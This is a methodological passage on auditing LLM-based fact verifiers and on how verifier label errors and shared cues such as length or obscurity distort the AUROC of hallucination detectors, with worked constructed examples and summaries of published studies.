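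*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement across versions when models judged search results. In one test, Gemini Flash was most accurate at version 3.6 and got worse in 3.7 and 3.8.

A model's name may not identify a fixed version either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve judges grade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection to detect unannounced model changes. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped responding partway through the study. Open models reduce this risk only if someone keeps a copy of the weights. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the original LLaMA weights used in FActScore's open estimator are no longer easy to obtain.

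When the verifier is updated, the evaluator can reuse the human labels on the stored audit claims to measure the new version's error rates without paying for new labels. If the old version still works, running both versions on the stored evaluation claims shows how much of any change in results comes from the verifier. If it doesn't, the evaluator can relabel the old claims with the new version, provided the evidence was saved too.

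### What to publish

The table lists what a reader needs to check or repeat the measurement, with values from the constructed example that audits 200 supported and 200 unsupported claims. The intervals treat claims as independent, so a real report would widen them to account for correlation between claims from the same answer.

| Item | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The written definition of "supported", and the rule for unresolved claims |
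| Verifier | Exact version, dates, settings, full prompt, and any code that changes a verdict |
| Claims and evidence | All 1,000 claims with the passages the verifier read |
| Audit table | Supported: 180 accepted, 20 rejected. Unsupported: 10 accepted, 190 rejected |
| Raw error rate | 18.5% (16.1% to 20.9%) |
| Corrected error rate | 10.0% (4.8% to 15.2%), by Rogan–Gladen |
| Second verifier | Raw 6.9%, corrected 10.0% (6.4% to 13.6%) |

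The report should also state how many replies the code couldn't parse and how it handled them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that letting two judges debate raised measured accuracy by up to 32 points. But the study's code had replaced unparseable first-round replies with a default answer and kept no record of how often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

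For a comparison between models, Fiedler also reports each model's *J*, the difference between them, and whether the models shared a correction. The report should also state which sources of random variation the intervals cover. The raw interval in the table covers only variation from the sampling of claims, which is why it is narrower than the corrected one and doesn't contain the true rate.

The second verifier should label the same claims using the same passages. If the corrected rates differ by more than their intervals allow, at least one verifier probably makes mistakes at different rates in the audit and in the evaluation. Agreement between the corrected rates doesn't rule out errors in the human labels, because both corrections depend on those labels.

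## Using the labels to grade hallucination detectors

Correcting a measured error rate fixes the overall figure but doesn't show which labels are wrong. That matters when researchers use the labels to grade hallucination detectors. These detectors cost far less than checking claims by web search, and some run while the model is still writing.

Some detectors measure the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote. Semantic entropy samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Other detectors are probes that read the model's internal activations. In Obeso and colleagues' study, a probe gives every token a probability of being hallucinated, and the score for a whole name or date is the highest probability among its tokens.

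The usual grade is AUROC (the AUC mentioned earlier), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unsupported claim higher than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Suppose a detector scores the eight claims about Maren Holloway like this:

| Claim | Detector's score | Careful reader | Verifier |
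|---|---|---|---|
| McGill University | 0.70 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Joined in 1931 | 0.60 | unsupported | supported |
| Retired in 1962 | 0.50 | supported | supported |
| Map of 1940 | 0.40 | supported | supported |
| From Halifax | 0.20 | supported | supported |
| Died in Ottawa | 0.10 | supported | unsupported |
| Canadian | 0.05 | supported | supported |
| Geologist | 0.02 | supported | supported |

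The detector ranks both claims the careful reader labeled unsupported above all six the reader labeled supported, so its AUROC is 1 by those labels. With the verifier's labels, only 8 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC falls to 0.67. The verifier's two mistakes cancelled out in the precision estimate, but here they lower the score of a detector that ranked every pair correctly.

### How random label errors lower the score

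Let *a* be the share of "unsupported" labels that are right and *b* the share of "supported" labels that are right. (The audit formulas called these *v*<sub>U</sub> and *v*<sub>S</sub>.) Let *θ* be the detector's true AUROC. Drawing one claim with each label gives four cases:

| Claim labelled unsupported | Claim labelled supported | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
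| truly unsupported | truly supported | *ab* | *θ* |
| truly unsupported | truly unsupported | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| truly supported | truly supported | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| truly supported | truly unsupported | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 1 − *θ* |

The last column assumes that label errors are random. That is, among claims that are truly supported, the verifier is no more likely to reject the ones the detector scores highly, and likewise for unsupported claims. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

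$$\text{observed AUROC}=0.5+(\theta-0.5)(a+b-1)$$

With a true AUROC of 0.90, *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.95, the observed value is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.80.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call AUROC noisy but unbiased when label errors are independent of the detector. That holds for the order of the detectors, because every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. But the formula shows that any amount of random error moves the scores themselves towards 0.5.

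The shrinkage gets worse as models improve, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the "unsupported" labels. The table applies the formula to a detector whose true AUROC is 0.90, graded with labels from the strict and lenient verifiers in the constructed example.

| Verifier | Model's true error rate | *a* | *b* | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
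| Lenient | 10% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Strict | 2% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Lenient | 2% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The same detector looks good in one row and almost useless in another. The strict verifier has the higher Youden's *J* but shrinks the score more, because the factor also depends on the true error rate *e* and the measured rate *m*:

$$a+b-1=J\,\frac{e(1-e)}{m(1-m)}$$

The two verifiers are about equally good at the 10% error rate if their labels are used only to rank detectors. The strict verifier flags more claims, so AUROC estimates based on its labels are less noisy.

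The criterion in the verifier's prompt also matters. For Llama-3-8B's short answers in Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's labels give *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.98 with the source-support prompt, and *a* = 0.86 and *b* = 0.92 with the factual-correctness prompt. If the errors were random, a detector of factual errors with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.71 with the first set of labels and 0.81 with the second.

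### When the verifier and the detector react to the same thing

Label errors are often not random, and they can make a worthless detector score higher than a useful one. Suppose half of a model's claims concern obscure subjects, and its true error rate is 10% on both obscure and familiar subjects. A detector that only recognizes obscurity then has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Suppose also that the strict verifier, whose false-alarm rate is 10% overall, wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims about obscure subjects and 2% of the others. Of the 185 claims in 1,000 that it labels unsupported, 69% are about obscure subjects, compared with 46% of the claims it accepts. Measured against these labels, the worthless detector's AUROC is 0.62, while a detector that ignores obscurity and has a true AUROC of 0.70 would score only 0.60.

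Santilli and colleagues found this kind of inflation in short question answering, where the shared cue was answer length. They graded eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models, changing only the rule that labelled answers right or wrong. One widely used rule is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Its F1 version penalizes extra words. If the reference is a single word, a three-word answer containing it scores 0.5, but a 48-word answer containing it scores 0.04. A cut-off of 0.5 labels most long answers wrong. One of the uncertainty methods multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so it also rates long answers as more uncertain, and the bad labels inflate its score.

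A detector that only counts an answer's words did about as well as real methods when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when they came from language-model judges. The judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers that four annotators had each labelled, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them. But they warn that using the same model as the judge and inside the detector could inflate the detector's score.

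Overlap rules are common in research on detectors. Valjakka and colleagues list papers that count an answer as correct when ROUGE-L exceeds 0.3 or 0.5, or when its text similarity to the reference exceeds 0.9. On their own 900 short answers, the ROUGE-L cut-offs that best matched human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even these agreed only modestly with the labels. They cite Janiak and colleagues (2025), among others, as finding that automatic metrics in question answering can overstate progress or rank methods wrongly.

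These length findings concern short answers, and claim-level verifiers don't use word overlap. Length can also be a real sign of error, because a longer answer has more room for a mistake. Agnimo and colleagues graded 46 uncertainty methods, partly on RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported passages. Among Llama 2 13B's answers, 27% of the shortest fifth contained such a passage, against 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty methods. Within each fifth, however, length did little better than chance, so a reader couldn't use it to decide which of two similarly long answers to distrust.

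Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested how well length alone predicts hallucination in long answers with web-search labels. They used answers from Obeso and colleagues' data, typically about 740 tokens long, and counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported. Length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, while their best detector reached 0.78 on one model and 0.74 on the other, so length explains little of the detector's performance.

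Their 10% cut-off makes the labels sensitive to false alarms. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, Claude wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. At that rate, an answer with no errors would usually count as hallucinated. But 55% of the larger model's answers stayed under the cut-off, so Claude's false alarms must be rarer in real answers, or concentrated in some of them.

Rarity is harder to rule out than length as an explanation for a detector's score. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated when Claude finds too little information about it, which should happen most often with obscure subjects. They also cite research showing that a model's activations indicate whether it has learned about an entity. A probe could therefore learn to flag unfamiliar names, and it would score well against the labels even when the names were right.

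The way Claude marks entities may also inflate the detectors' measured performance. When an error lies in the relation between two real things, Claude often marks a whole phrase, such as one saying that a treaty was never ratified because of a particular senator. Correct entities are more often a single name or date. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so longer phrases tend to score higher whatever they contain. This would help the uncertainty scores as much as the probes, since all the token-level methods use the same rule. Grading phrase length alone as a detector would show how large the effect is.

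### Claude Opus 4 in place of Claude Sonnet 4

Obeso and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the annotator by having Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The table gives AUROC for two probes, one built on the model that wrote the answers and one on a larger model.

| Probe | Labels from Claude Sonnet 4 | Labels from Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
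| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

The probes were trained on Sonnet's labels, but their scores rose by about 0.01 when they were graded against Opus's labels instead. This is decent evidence that the probes didn't overfit to mistakes that only Sonnet makes, since such overfitting should have lowered their scores.

If the probe's score stays the same when one annotator replaces the other, that is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. Both annotators come from Anthropic and use web search, so they probably share some mistakes. For example, if both reject true claims about obscure people because the search finds nothing, swapping them changes neither those labels nor the probe's score.

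If label errors are random, even a perfect detector can't score above (*a* + *b*)/2. The human check of 50 entities found Sonnet's labels right 84% of the time. At that accuracy, the ceiling is at most 0.92 and probably lower, but the best probe scored 0.93 on one set of long answers. One explanation is that the sample is too small to be precise. Sonnet's true accuracy could be as high as 92%, which would raise the ceiling enough to remove the conflict. The other explanation is that the probe reproduces some of Sonnet's mistakes.

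Tests with other kinds of labels are more informative. The table compares the best uncertainty score with the stronger type of probe, which also trains a small set of weights added to the model.

| Test set | Source of labels | Llama-3.1-8B: uncertainty / probe | Llama-3.3-70B: uncertainty / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Claude with web search | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
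| TriviaQA (short answers) | comparison with known answers | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.98 |
| MATH (worked problems) | a model's check of the final answer | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.88 |

The probes still lead without Claude's labels, though by less, so they do detect real errors. Some of their lead on long answers may come from learning how Claude labels, which the uncertainty scores weren't trained to do. But the tasks also differ, and sampling-based methods tend to work better on short answers, so the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

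### Qwen in place of Llama

Agnimo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to label answers from three models on three tasks, then relabelled the same answers with Qwen2.5 72B, a judge from another company. The detectors' scores stayed the same, as did the extracted claims and retrieved evidence for long answers.

The order of the detectors barely changed. Across the nine combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between the two sets of AUROC scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.995, where 1 means an identical order.

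The labels were much less stable. On Mistral 7B's long answers, the two judges agreed on only 72% of the labels. The Llama judge labelled 89% of those answers as errors, so a judge that called every answer an error would have agreed with it more often than Qwen did. The correlation between the two judges' quality scores was 0.43 for Mistral 7B, against 0.93 or more for the other two models. The judges clearly did not put Mistral 7B's answers in the same order of quality, although the paper's main text gives a shared order as the reason the detector rankings were stable.

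One possible explanation is random label error, which shrinks every detector's score by the same factor without changing their ranking. Another is that both judges make the same kind of mistake and favour the same detectors. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and Agnimo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the judge tests sensitivity, not correctness.

A high correlation over about 45 detectors also doesn't show which of the top few is best. Much of the order is easy to reproduce because several detectors are variants of one method and a few are reliably bad. On Mistral 7B's long answers, all the scores were between 0.45 and 0.62, so even the best detectors were weak.

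The choice of judge can also change which answers count. On short questions, both judges excluded refusals and answers they couldn't verify. Of Llama 2 7B's 2,000 answers, the Llama judge excluded 233 and the Qwen judge excluded 511, so the detectors were tested on partly different sets of answers.

### Grading on human labels

An evaluator who has audited the verifier could try to undo the shrinkage:

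$$\hat\theta=0.5+\frac{\text{observed AUROC}-0.5}{a+b-1}$$

This correction turns the 0.80 in the first calculation back into 0.90. But if the audit only narrows *a* to between 0.70 and 0.90, the corrected score could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.96. When the verifier and detector share a cue, the correction increases the error. It would raise the worthless obscurity detector's score from 0.62 to 0.74.

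Grading the detector directly on the audited claims avoids both problems, because the verifier's labels no longer enter the score, but the score is less precise. If a random audit of 300 claims includes 30 unsupported ones, a detector's AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. With 150 supported and 150 unsupported claims, the margin would be about ±0.04. An audit that includes extra rejected claims, weighted as described earlier, comes closer to an even split.
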